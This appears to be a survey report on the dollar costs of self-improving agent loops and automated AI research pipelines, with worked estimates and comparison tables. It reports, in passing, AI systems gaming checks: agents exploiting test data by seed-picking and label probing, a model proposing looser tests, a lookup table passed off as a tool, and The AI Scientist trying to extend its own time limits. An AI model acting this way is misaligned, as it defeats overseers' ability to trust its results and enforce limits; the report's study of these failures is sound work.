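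In the inner loop, a research agent works on a coding problem with a measurable goal, such as training a model to reach higher accuracy. It writes a solution, checks its score, and tries again until it has spent a fixed number of dollars on tokens and computing time. It then submits one solution, and the system scores that solution on hidden data. An agent's grade is its average hidden score across all the tasks:

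g(a) = (1/T) × Σ r_t(x_t)

Here T is the number of tasks, x_t is the solution that agent a submits for task t, and r_t is the hidden score. The tasks cover machine learning, hard optimisation puzzles like those in programming contests, and improvements to other agents' scaffolds.

In the outer loop, another agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, then rewrites the code of the best research agent so far. The new version replaces the old one only if it gets a higher grade. Claude Opus 4.7 powered the outer loop, and Gemini 3 Flash, a much cheaper model, powered the inner one. Srikanth and colleagues could afford the stronger model in the outer loop because testing an agent costs far more than proposing one.

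The main run lasted 8 days and produced 100 agents: the original and 99 proposed rewrites. The system accepted seven of the rewrites, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749 on the same tasks. In two further complete runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

In STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine, a new version can score higher by making more model calls. AIDE² fixes the budget per task, so an agent has to get more out of the same money. The final agent did this partly by using a short summary in its prompts, where the original agent had included its full history in every prompt. By the end of a run, the final agent's prompts were about 7 times smaller than the original's on one outside benchmark and about 50 times smaller on two others, which left more money for further attempts.

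The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on four benchmarks not used in the search. In programming-contest tasks with a $20 budget per attempt, the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with the final agent, compared with 1,796 for Anthropic's more expensive Claude Fable 5 with the original agent.

Srikanth and colleagues don't report the total cost, or the budgets and number of tasks in the search, so any estimate is loose. They allowed Gemini 3 Flash $5 per attempt on two of the outside benchmarks. If the search used the same limit, testing 100 agents on ten tasks, with three attempts at each, would cost $15,000. Anything from 10 to 60 attempts per agent seems plausible, which gives a range of $5,000 to $30,000.

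Under the published spending limits for the later checks, testing four agents on three of the outside benchmarks could cost up to $3,500, and testing the original and final agents with three different models, at $20 per attempt, up to $19,900. These checks may therefore have cost as much as producing the result.

### The ignition test

Srikanth and colleagues tested whether the better research agents that AIDE² produced are also better at improving research agents. If they are, each round of self-improvement could speed up the next. For this "ignition test," they put the best agent from the first 50 steps of the main run in charge of the outer loop, and compared it with the human-built agent in the same role. Both versions started from the same research agent and ran for 50 steps, with three seeds each.

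The average final grade was 0.780 with the improved agent in charge and 0.782 with the human-built one. The improved agent's average took about 20 steps to reach its final level and the human-built agent's took about 40, but the researchers consider three seeds too few to conclude that the improved agent was faster. They call a firmer answer "prohibitively costly" because it would need more seeds and a full set of outside benchmarks for every final agent.

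As a rough estimate, suppose final grades vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01. With three seeds per version, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 0.008, four times the observed difference. Detecting a true difference of 0.005 would require a standard error of about 0.0025, which takes 32 seeds per version. Testing the resulting 3,200 agents would cost $480,000 at the assumed $150 each, not including any outside benchmarks.

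The six runs they did complete tested about 300 agents, three times as many as the main run. The main run and its two repeats bring the project's total to about 600, so its searches cost about six times as much as one 100-agent run.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues got a clearer answer to a similar question, partly because their tests were much cheaper. They took meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards and had them improve a task agent for grading mathematics, with five runs per condition. After 50 iterations, the median gain in accuracy was 62 percentage points with an evolved meta agent and zero with the original one. By their token figures, each of these runs cost roughly $55 to $80. But their original meta agent was deliberately simple and rarely produced a working grader. The ignition test was much harder because it compared the improved agent with a product of two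 years' engineering. Together, the results suggest that a loop can turn a poor improver into a decent one, but they don't settle whether it can surpass a good one.

### Why the prices differ so much

The table lists the cost of one run of each system. Figures marked "est." are the estimates made above, and the others are the researchers' own.

| System | Models | Size of run | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
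| *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* | OpenAI models | One search per subject area | Beat the hand-designed agents it was compared with | $300 to $500 |
| *Gödel Agent* | – | 30 iterations | New answering strategies for four question sets | $15 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini | 15 iterations | 17% to 53% on 50 SWE-bench bugs | $7,000 |
| Group-Evolving Agents, SWE-bench | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Sonnet 4.5 | 30 iterations, 60 agents | 20.0% to 71.0% | $13,000 |
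| Group-Evolving Agents, Polyglot | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Sonnet 4.5 | 20 iterations, 40 agents | 38.2% to 88.3% | $1,500 |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o | 100 iterations | 0% to 71% on paper review; 0.060 to 0.372 on robot rewards | $225 to $305 (est.) |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine, DeepSWE | GPT-6 Astra | 2,877 million blended tokens | 68.8% to 82.1% | $14,400 to $23,000 (est.) |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine, robot rewards | Nemotron 3 Ultra | About 21 agents | 0.365, against 0.306 with fixed tests | $24 to $27 |
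| AIDE² | Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 Flash | 100 agents | 0.703 to 0.778 | $5,000 to $30,000 (est.) |

Cost depends heavily on both the benchmark and the model, and the price list from Weng and colleagues helps separate the two effects. With either Claude model, 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about six times as much as 60 Polyglot tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine's seventyfold difference also reflected a switch to o3-mini for Polyglot. Running Polyglot on Sonnet 4.5 costs $60, twelve times as much as on o3-mini. So the harder tasks account for roughly a factor of six and the more expensive model for roughly a factor of twelve, although the agents also differed.

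The gap between the extremes is much wider. One SWE-bench task takes many rounds and costs about $6 with Sonnet 4.5. In Hyperagents, the starting agent reads a paper and answers in a single call, so a review costs between one and two cents with GPT-4o, or perhaps a few cents if the token count is an underestimate.

The number of agents, by contrast, ranges only from 16 in the Self-Improving Coding Agent to about 100 in Hyperagents and AIDE².

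## How far can cheaper search and testing cut the bill?

The cheapest published search for a better coding agent cost $4.03, compared with $22,000 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench. Most of that drop comes from cheaper models and much of the rest from smaller searches, so better search methods explain only part of it. Researchers have tried to reduce every term in the cost formula, including the number of agents a loop tests, the number of tasks in each test and the cost of each task.

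### Fewer tasks per agent

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests every new working agent on 60 tasks, however badly it is doing. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tests agents one task at a time instead. At each step, the system either creates a new agent or gives an existing agent one more task, and agents with better records are more likely to get it.

The system also has a different rule for choosing parents. A high-scoring agent can have poor descendants, while a mediocre one can start a productive line. So the system scores each agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants:

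clade score = tasks the clade has passed / tasks the clade has attempted

Suppose an agent passed 4 of 10 tasks, and its two children passed 14 of 20 and 12 of 20. Its own score is 40%, but its clade score is 30/50, or 60%. For each agent, the system draws a random number from a distribution centred near its clade score, and the agent with the highest number becomes the next parent. The distribution is wider when the clade has attempted few tasks, which gives little-tested agents a chance of being chosen.

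The system adds an agent whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. Under that rule, 800 tests support about 55 agents, with about 15 tests each. At 60 tests per agent, the same 800 tests would cover only 13 agents.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues compared three systems that started from the same agent, used the same models and had a budget of 800 tests each:

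| | SWE-bench score | CPU-hours | Polyglot score | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |

On SWE-bench, the Self-Improving Coding Agent ran into repeated errors after 360 tests. The two Gödel Machines had the same number of tests, so the saving in CPU-hours doesn't mean a similar saving in API fees. The CPU saving comes mainly from running edits and tests in parallel, which keeps processors from sitting idle. At an assumed 5 cents per CPU-hour, the 714 hours saved on SWE-bench are worth $36.

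The whole project cost about $5,000, which covered all three methods and a longer run of 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench bugs. The longer run raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. In total, the project ran more than 12,000 tests at about $0.40 each, compared with $5.83 per test for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Much of the difference probably comes from the models, since the SWE-bench tests ran on GPT-5 mini, a small, cheap model.

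The lead in scores is also less certain than the lead in hours, because 56.7% and 53.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks differ by only two tasks, 34 against 32. Clade scores predicted an agent's best descendant better than the agent's own score did, with a correlation of 0.78 against 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. But those figures give more weight to agents with more tests, and with equal weights the gap narrows to 0.51 against 0.41.

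Wang, Piękos and colleagues themselves noticed another drawback of testing one task at a time. Easy tasks finish first, so agents with few results look better than they are. This bias had almost disappeared after 50 tests, but the average agent gets far fewer.

### More information from each test

In most of these loops, an agent rewrites its code after studying one failed task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent compare two logs from earlier attempts. The logs can come from the same agent on different tasks, which helps to separate a recurring weakness from a one-off mistake, or from two agents on the same task, so that one can learn from the other's approach. The comparison requires no extra tests because the logs already exist.

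Liu and colleagues ran this system and the Huxley-Gödel Machine on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open-weight model, with 200 tests and 24 new agents each. On Polyglot, this system raised the score from 50.8% to 93.2%, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9%. On SWE-bench, it raised the score from 68.3% to 78.3%, compared with 73.3% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The Polyglot result held up on the full set of 225 tasks. The Polyglot agent also beat the starting agent on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark it had not trained on, scoring 26.7% against 16.7%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could afford few repeats.

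Using small models doesn't always make a search cheap. The Polyglot search took 40 hours on eight H100s (Nvidia chips that are faster than the A100), and the SWE-bench search took 96 hours. At an assumed $2.50 per GPU-hour, the searches cost about $800 and $1,900. Each run had 224 steps, counting both tests and edits, so the cost per step was about $3.60 on Polyglot and $8.60 on SWE-bench, which is more than the Darwin Gödel Machine cost per SWE-bench task with a commercial model.

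The hardware was probably idle for much of the time, because the model uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token and the Polyglot search ran just two jobs in parallel. Groups pay for idle time when they rent GPUs by the hour, but not when they pay per token.

### Asking a model instead of running tests

Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, built a system called SIFT on top of the Darwin Gödel Machine's code. A judge model reads the source code of two agents and picks the one more likely to do well, without seeing any test tasks. SIFT compares each new agent with up to ten of the strongest existing ones, then uses the wins and losses to estimate a strength θ for every agent, such that:

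P(agent i beats agent j) = θ_i / (θ_i + θ_j)

An agent with strength 3 should win three out of four comparisons against an agent with strength 1. SIFT uses the ranking by strength, together with test scores, to choose which agents become parents and which get tested first. It can therefore build on a promising agent before its test results arrive.

A comparison costs $0.044, so ten cost $0.44. Testing an agent on 50 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini costs $6. The table gives the cost of three complete runs:

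| Model under test | Judge | New agents | API cost | CPU-hours | Duration | Score on 225 Polyglot tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 30 | $34.30 | 224 | 6.7 hours | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | GPT-5.4 | 30 | $33.70 | 188 | 6.8 hours | 32.0% |
| o3-mini | GPT-5.4 | 20 | $86.80 | 59 | 2.1 hours | 35.1% |

The paper is inconsistent about the o3-mini run. Its text gives a cost of $150 and a compute time of 42 CPU-hours for a search of up to 30 agents.

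With models this cheap, processor time becomes a noticeable part of the total cost. At 5 cents per CPU-hour, 224 CPU-hours add $11 to SIFT's $34 API bill. The 2,385 CPU-hours that the Darwin Gödel Machine used on Polyglot would cost about $119, more than three times that API bill.

The o3-mini run's score can fairly be compared with the original Darwin Gödel Machine's 30.7%, because both runs used the same model and the same 225 tasks and started from the same score. Three more SIFT runs scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. The comparison with the Huxley-Gödel Machine is weaker, because its 30.5% may come from fewer tasks. Fu and colleagues list it as a score on 225 tasks, but no whole number of tasks out of 225 gives 30.5%. The figure matches 18 out of 59, and Liu and colleagues describe that experiment's Polyglot set as a 60-task subset.

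Fu and colleagues cite a cost of $22,000 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, but that was for SWE-bench. Its Polyglot run probably cost under $900, compared with $87 for SIFT. More than half of that difference would come from SIFT's use of a cheaper model to write the changes. SIFT used GPT-5 mini, at $0.12 per change, while the Darwin Gödel Machine used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at an assumed $5.83. SIFT also produced a quarter as many agents.

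The judge seems to have improved the score more than it reduced the cost. Without a judge, SIFT scored 29.8% with o3-mini. Judging cost $15.70 in the run that scored 35.1%. With the cheaper GPT-5 mini as the judge, the score was 31.6%, so most of the gain was lost.

### Predicting the value of an edit

In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), Darzi, Balija and He used a simple formula instead of a judge. The formula predicts an agent's score from its parent's score and eight numbers that summarise the text of the edit. In each of 24 steps, the model proposes eight edits, and the system tests only the one with the highest predicted score.

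To fit the formula, each run starts with 96 trial edits and tests each one four times on 16 tasks, for a total of 6,144 tests. On HumanEval+, a set of short Python exercises, testing the parents takes another 1,152. Fitting therefore uses 7,296 of the run's 8,496 tests (86%). Those 7,296 tests would be enough to test 152 more agents.

Darzi and colleagues gave the prediction formula and the Huxley-Gödel Machine's selection rule the same number of tests, so their experiment measures whether prediction gives a better result for the same money. They ran each method twelve times on two benchmarks with two models. The formula's average score was higher in all four settings, by 0.1 to 2.7 percentage points. On HumanEval+ with GPT-4o, the formula averaged 87.0% and the selection rule 85.1%, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.9 to 4.7 points, so the lead could be due to chance.

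The papers don't report costs in dollars. If each test uses 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the 9,280 tests in a Polyglot run would cost about $195 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Searching without any tests

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) uses no benchmark tests during the search. Each agent reads records of earlier self-modifications, including failed commands and the responses to them, and then edits its own code. Evolving two lines of agents for ten generations cost $6.52 in total with GPT-5.6 models, or $4.03 with DeepSeek V4 models.

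Searches guided by ten SWE-bench tasks cost between $7.53 and $12.35, so removing the tests saved $1 to $6. The results were competitive but uneven. With DeepSeek, the two final agents scored 73.0% and 71.9% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, up from 65.2%. On a multilingual version of SWE-bench, one agent improved from 68.3% to 73.3% and the other fell to 66.7%.

Finding out which agent was better required testing them. Yang and colleagues tested the starting agent and the two final ones on 269 tasks each. Based on their published costs per task, the tests cost about $21 with DeepSeek, five times as much as the search.

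### Keeping notes instead of changing the agent

Wang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Centric Self-Improvement*, leave the agent alone and improve a shared set of notes. After each attempt at a task, an agent posts what worked and what failed to a forum. Other agents support or dispute these claims, and a model condenses the discussion into advice for the next generation. They compared this with the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents on the same 50 tasks per benchmark, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and ten generations for every system:

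| | Shared notes | Hyperagents | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot | 68.0% for $126 | 52% for $190 | 58% for $281 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 64.0% for $208 | 42% for $431 | 54% for $713 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 86.7% for $76 | 70% for $234 | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder puzzles) | 82.7% for $80 | 60% for $188 | – |

The costs cover every model call, including the forum discussions. But the notes system's score may not measure the same thing as the Darwin Gödel Machine's, which is normally that of a single agent. The notes system stops working on a task once an agent solves it, which saves money but suggests that a task counts as solved if any of up to ten attempts succeeds. An agent that learned nothing but had a 20% chance of solving each task on each attempt would solve about 89% of them within ten independent attempts.

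The three systems also had different rules for retrying failed Polyglot tasks, and the notes system was run three times while the other two were run only once each.

A test on new tasks gives cleaner evidence that the notes help. Wang, Yoon and colleagues froze the notes and tried them on 20 Polyglot tasks that both of their models had failed. Haiku 4.5's own notes raised its score from 3.3% to 11.7%, a gain of between one and two tasks. But seven of the 20 tasks were exercises that the notes already covered in another programming language.

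The $713 in the table is the cost of running the original Darwin Gödel Machine method with a cheaper model and ten generations instead of 80 iterations. That is about a thirtieth of what the method cost in 2025, though on a different set of bugs.

### Do cheap judgments let bad changes through?

Fu and colleagues compared their judge's ranking of 50 agents with the agents' test scores. The rank correlation (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.68 when the judge read complete source files and 0.40 when it read only lists of changes. Darzi and colleagues' formula did worse, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.34.

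But small benchmark tests can mislead too. On Terminal-Bench, the agent with the highest score during the search solved 19 of 50 tasks but averaged 28.1% on the full benchmark, slightly below the starting agent's 29.2%. The judge's top choice solved 18 of the 50 and averaged 36.7% on the full benchmark. The judge had identified from the code alone that the first agent's main new feature was switched off by default.

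A cheaper judge is riskier near the top of the ranking. GPT-5 ranked 20 agents about as accurately overall as a stronger model, GPT-5.4, but it was no better than chance at ordering its own top five. These results come from one search per judge.

During the Polyglot searches, the model that diagnosed failures sometimes suggested loosening the tests, for example by extending time limits. Fu and colleagues blocked such changes by restricting which files an agent could edit.

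### If the Darwin Gödel Machine fully tested one agent in five

Of the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 agents on SWE-bench, 41 went beyond the first 10 tasks to the full 60. The estimate below assumes that a judge had chosen only 16 of those 41, one in five of all the agents, for the remaining 50 tasks. It uses Zhang and colleagues' figure of $5.83 per task and SIFT's price for ten comparisons per working agent.

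| | Original plan | One in five fully tested |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 tasks, 80 agents | $4,670 | $4,670 |
| Next 50 tasks | $11,960 (41 agents) | $4,670 (16 agents) |
| Writing 80 changes (assumed $5.83 each) | $470 | $470 |
| Judging 41 agents | – | $18 |
| Estimated total | $17,100 | $9,800 |

The estimate for the original plan is about $4,900 below the reported $22,000. If 200-task tests explain the gap, they would still be needed, and the new total would be about $14,700. If a higher cost per working agent explains it, the new total would be about $12,200. The saving is therefore between a third and just under a half. It is limited because every agent still has to attempt the first ten tasks. Using four tasks for that check, as SIFT does, would save another $2,200.

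Switching to a cheaper model would save more. Weng and colleagues estimate that Claude Haiku 4.5 costs $2 per task. At that rate, the original testing plan would cost about $6,200, including the same $470 for writing changes. Using the cheaper model and running fewer full tests would lower the total to about $3,700.

Running fewer full tests also increases the risk of missing the best agent. If the system chose 16 of the 41 agents at random, it would include the best one 39% of the time. If scores and judgments follow a normal distribution, a judge with a rank correlation of 0.68 would include it about 95% of the time, and one with a correlation of 0.40 about 75% of the time.

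The choice of parents would also be less reliable, because the 25 agents that missed the full test would each have a noisy score based on only ten tasks. The loop would pick many parents largely by luck unless it also used the judge's ranking, as SIFT does.

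## What does an automated AI scientist cost per paper or finding?

Published prices range from $6 for a weak manuscript to an average of $3,765 for a research project that usually beats a published method. Most of these systems are research loops, which don't change their own scaffold. The price depends mainly on how much experimenting a project needs, and it usually excludes the human work of judging the result's quality.

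### How the pipeline spends money

The best-known pipeline is The AI Scientist, from Sakana AI and several universities. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. In the original, people supply a working program, such as one that trains a small language model on Shakespeare. A language model proposes research ideas based on that program and searches the literature to discard any too similar to existing work. For each remaining idea, it edits the program and runs up to five experiments of at most two hours each, with up to four attempts to fix a crash. It then writes a paper section by section, with up to 20 rounds of searching for citations. Finally, an automated reviewer generates five reviews and combines them into a verdict.

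Every step incurs API fees, but only the experiments need GPUs. In their paper on *AIM*, a system for managing research ideas, Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) argue that the main cost is implementing and verifying an idea rather than proposing it, as in scaffold loops.

*The AI Scientist* (2024), which introduced the system of that name, reports a cost of about $15 per paper, mostly API fees for coding and writing. A run of about 50 ideas took 12 hours on eight H100s, or roughly two GPU-hours per idea. According to *AquiLLM* (2026), a study of open-weight models for research groups, renting an H100 in September 2026 cost $2 to $3.50 an hour from specialist companies and $7 to $11 from the largest cloud providers. At the specialist rates, two GPU-hours cost $4 to $7, which is less than the API fees.

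An independent test cost even less per paper. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) tried the system on recommender systems, which suggest products or films to users. Of 12 ideas, 5 failed and 7 became manuscripts, for a total of $42 in API fees, or $6 per manuscript. The experiments were simpler than Sakana's, and the researchers judged the papers to be of relatively low quality. They also spent 25 hours on the test, not counting the initial setup, or about three and a half hours per manuscript. Most of that was an undergraduate's time, but even at $15 an hour it would cost more than $50 per manuscript, about nine times the API fees.

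The newer version of The AI Scientist writes its own code without a starting program, tries many variations, and builds on the most promising ones. Yamada and colleagues report its running time instead of a dollar cost, from several hours to a limit of 15 hours per paper. For each paper they sent to a conference workshop, they allowed 57 experiments of up to an hour each. If every experiment used a whole H100 for the full hour, the GPUs would cost $114 to $200 per paper, plus API fees, though most experiments were probably shorter.

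Cutting this budget makes the papers worse. When the researchers varied the number of experiments in the later stages, the automated reviewer gave higher scores to papers based on more experiments. The researchers also list shallow experiments, which result from fixed computing budgets, among the system's common failures. Spending limits have to be enforced from outside the system, because it sometimes tried to extend its own time limits when an experiment ran over. In one run, it saved a copy of its model at every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage.

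### What an accepted paper costs

Cost per paper is a poor measure of value, because a system can always lower it by doing less work on each paper. Cost per paper accepted by human reviewers is a better measure, though the evidence is limited.

Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers from the newer version to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones. One paper got scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance, and the researchers withdrew it as planned. The other two did not qualify. The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, while the main conference accepted 32%. The researchers judged that none of the three papers met the main conference's standard.

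If one submission in N succeeds, the cost of an accepted paper is:

N × (d × (g + s) + r)

Here d is the number of drafts generated for each submission, g is the cost of generating a draft, s is the cost of a person reading it to decide whether to submit it, and r is the cost of peer review. The number of drafts matters because Yamada and colleagues picked the most promising outputs by hand at each stage. They write that without this selection, the system would have produced the same three papers along with others, at a greater total cost.

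The table assumes that a draft costs $15 and takes half an hour to read, and that three reviewers spend three hours each on a submission. It prices everyone's time at $150 an hour, the rate Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid human researchers in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The hours and the number of drafts are guesses.

| | 1 in 3 accepted, 1 draft per submission | 1 in 3 accepted, 10 drafts per submission | 1 in 20 accepted, 10 drafts per submission |
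|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts per accepted paper | 3 | 30 | 200 |
| Generating drafts | $45 | $450 | $3,000 |
| Choosing what to submit | $225 | $2,250 | $15,000 |
| Peer review | $4,050 | $4,050 | $27,000 |
| Total | $4,320 | $6,750 | $45,000 |

In each column, generating the drafts accounts for less than 7% of the total, so it would be worth paying a lot more for better drafts. In the middle column, a system that cost $150 per draft but doubled the acceptance rate to two in three would lower the total from $6,750 to $5,400.

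One acceptance in three submissions gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 91% for the true acceptance rate. At face value, the AI papers needed three reviewed submissions per acceptance, about twice the workshop's average of 1.4. Reviewers are usually unpaid, so whoever runs the system doesn't pay for their work. Yamada and colleagues warn that automated papers could overwhelm peer review.

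Automated review is a cheap alternative, but it doesn't yet filter papers well. On human-written papers from 2025, the automated reviewer of Yamada and colleagues had about the same balanced accuracy as human reviewers (66%), but it accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected. The comparable figure for humans, from an earlier experiment at another conference, was 17%. If one AI draft in ten deserved acceptance and the reviewer's error rates were the same for AI drafts, it would accept 55 of every 100 drafts, including about 8 of the 10 good ones. People would still have to read those 55, only 15% of which would be good.

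A paper can also be useful without passing peer review. One idea that The AI Scientist proposed closely resembled work that a human team later published in a physics journal, although the human team carried it out better. Yamada and colleagues recommend treating the system's papers as hints for people to follow up. On that view, the $15 covers only the hint, and the follow-up work is an additional cost.

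### Newer pipelines

By late 2026, some pipelines cost far more per project. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) report that *ScientistTwo*, a system from Google, costs an average of $3,765 and takes two to three days per research cycle. The system starts from a published paper and tries to beat its method. It tests ideas on a small part of the benchmark, and only those that beat the published method there go on to the full benchmark. It uses the results to come up with better ideas, removes parts of the winning method to see which ones matter, and runs extra experiments in response to simulated reviewers.

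The system improved on 86 of 107 papers, by an average of 25.2%. If the unsuccessful cycles cost as much as the successful ones, the total was about $403,000, or $4,700 per improvement. That is more than 300 times the price of a 2024 AI Scientist paper, but it pays for a measurable result. The gains may be overstated because the system uses the full benchmark to decide which ideas to keep and refine, so some winning scores will be partly luck. Another caveat is that the papers' high ratings came from AI reviewers.

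Revising an existing paper costs less. *AppliedScientist* (2026) describes a system that responds to five rounds of AI reviews by running new experiments and rewriting the paper. Each revision takes about nine hours on one GPU and costs about $65, mostly in API fees. Testing it on 30 papers cost roughly $2,000, and the researchers could not afford to test 100. In the first six papers they list, the system fixed 32 of 41 weaknesses in execution but only 1 of 8 in the underlying idea, so more computing doesn't seem to fix a weak idea.

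In other projects, API fees are a minor expense. *MatHarness* (2026) describes a pipeline for materials science that ran 191 quantum-mechanical simulations, using about 970 GPU-hours. At H100 rates from specialist companies, that would cost between $1,900 and $3,400. The researchers estimated that the language model cost no more than the low tens of dollars. They didn't record total token use, so this estimate could be far too low, but the simulations would still be the main expense if the model had cost ten times as much.

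*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) gives figures for GPU time, tokens and human supervision, which is rare. An agent spent ten weeks designing and testing neural networks for image recognition. About 90% of that time was spent training or waiting for a free machine. The project used about 2,400 GPU-hours and tens of millions of tokens, and a person supervised it for one to two hours a day while it was active. The dollar estimates below assume supervision five days a week.

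| Ten-week architecture project | Amount | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Tens of millions of tokens | Probably under $1,000 |
| GPUs | 2,400 hours at $2 to $3.50 | $4,800 to $8,400 |
| Supervision | 50 to 100 hours at $150 | $7,500 to $15,000 |

Supervision probably cost more than the GPUs, and the researchers make no claim that the agent was cheaper than a human.

Research that needs no GPUs can be cheap. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), an agent running on the open-weight model GLM-4.7 searched for better ways to find recurring patterns in data. Its 229 million tokens would cost a few hundred dollars, and the server cost $21. But 57% of the tokens went to finding problems with the setup, including a stalled loop and an incorrect benchmark. The search that reached the best score used 97.9 million tokens, and the researchers expect a similar search in a new field to take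 about 100 million.

A flat subscription can lower the price further. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes groups of agents run on two Claude and two ChatGPT subscriptions, for $800 a month in total. Starting from an empty folder, the agents produced a full set of research notes in about a day and a draft paper within hours after that. Even if they worked on only one project at a time, a draft would cost less than $55. The same models cost more through an API, and the subscription prices may not last. The researchers could not review the output as fast as the agents produced it.

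### The price of rebuilding a published tool

A cost per success is easier to calculate when the task has a clear target. *ReproBAIT*, for example, compares each rebuilt biological tool with the original. The average attempt cost $21, and success rates varied widely between models and tools.

One of the tools is ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences to fit a given shape. Four models made six attempts each, with 12 hours on a single GPU per attempt. The table shows how often each model reached 90% or 100% of the original tool's score, and the cost per success, including failed attempts.

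| Model | Cost per attempt | Reached 90% | Cost per success | Reached 100% | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $31.24 | 6 of 6 | $31 | 5 of 6 | $37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $7.96 | 2 of 6 | $24 | 0 of 6 | – |
| Kimi K3 | $17.90 | 2 of 6 | $54 | 0 of 6 | – |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | $19.78 | 0 of 6 | – | 0 of 6 | – |

GPT-5.6 Sol is the best value for someone who needs 90% of the original performance, and Claude Opus 5 is the only one of the four that reached 100%. These prices may be lower than for an unfamiliar tool, because ProteinMPNN's code is public and the models may have memorized parts of it. An automated check found signs of memorization in 17 of the 24 attempts.

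With RFdiffusion3, a more complex tool that generates protein structures, 24 attempts cost about $750 in total and none clearly succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts cost $4.58 each and scored between 89.5% and 105.3% of the original, but it had built a lookup table of known protein structures rather than a tool that generates new ones. Without a check for this, those failed attempts would have looked like the best value in the study.

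### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on what automated research costs. In an April 2026 experiment described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. The problem is how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. It stands in for a future when people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

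The strong model had about 4 billion parameters and the weak one about 0.5 billion, so a training run took less than two hours. The agents trained the strong model to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, without seeing the correct labels. The score was the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the weak teacher's accuracy, s is the strong model's accuracy after training, and c is its accuracy when trained on correct labels. If w is 60%, s is 70% and c is 80%, the PGR is 0.5.

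Each agent worked in its own isolated environment, starting from a different vague suggestion. The agents chose their own experiments and shared findings and code through a forum. They reached a PGR of 0.97 in five days and 800 agent-hours. This cost about $18,000 in API calls and computing, or $22 per agent-hour. Two of the researchers had previously spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. If they worked eight hours a day at $150 an hour, their time would have cost about $16,800, so the agents got a much better score for roughly the same money. But the researchers were adjusting known methods rather than looking for new ones.

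The $18,000 covers one team of agents. A second team of nine agents, which weren't given different starting points, made much less progress. If it ran for as long as the first, the two teams together cost about $36,000.

The score of 0.97 is also less reliable than it looks, because the agents could submit predictions without limit and the test data therefore guided their search. Some agents cheated by retraining with many random seeds and keeping the luckiest result. Others changed one prediction at a time and used the change in score to work out the correct label. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, says that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries. Nobody on the team had predicted the tricks, so people had to spend time finding them.

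The researchers then tried two of the agents' methods on new kinds of data, and tested one method on a production model:

| Where they tried it | Result |
|---|---|
| Mathematics, best method | PGR of 0.94 |
| Coding, best method | PGR of 0.47, about twice the best human-tuned method |
| Mathematics, other method | PGR of 0.75 |
| Coding, other method | Worse than no improvement |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training system | Gain of 0.5 points, within the noise |

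Anthropic's summary calls the method in the last row the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 in the original search, so the best method may still be untested at that scale. They suspect they applied the tested method poorly, but they also found that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models used in the search. The $18,000 has so far produced a very good solution for two small models but no gain for a large one.

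A follow-up in August was cheaper and produced more general results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models, including deception and flattery. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, and each method got about half an hour of training on one H200, a newer Nvidia chip. An agent cost about $4 an hour in API fees. (April's $22 included computing, so the two rates aren't comparable.)

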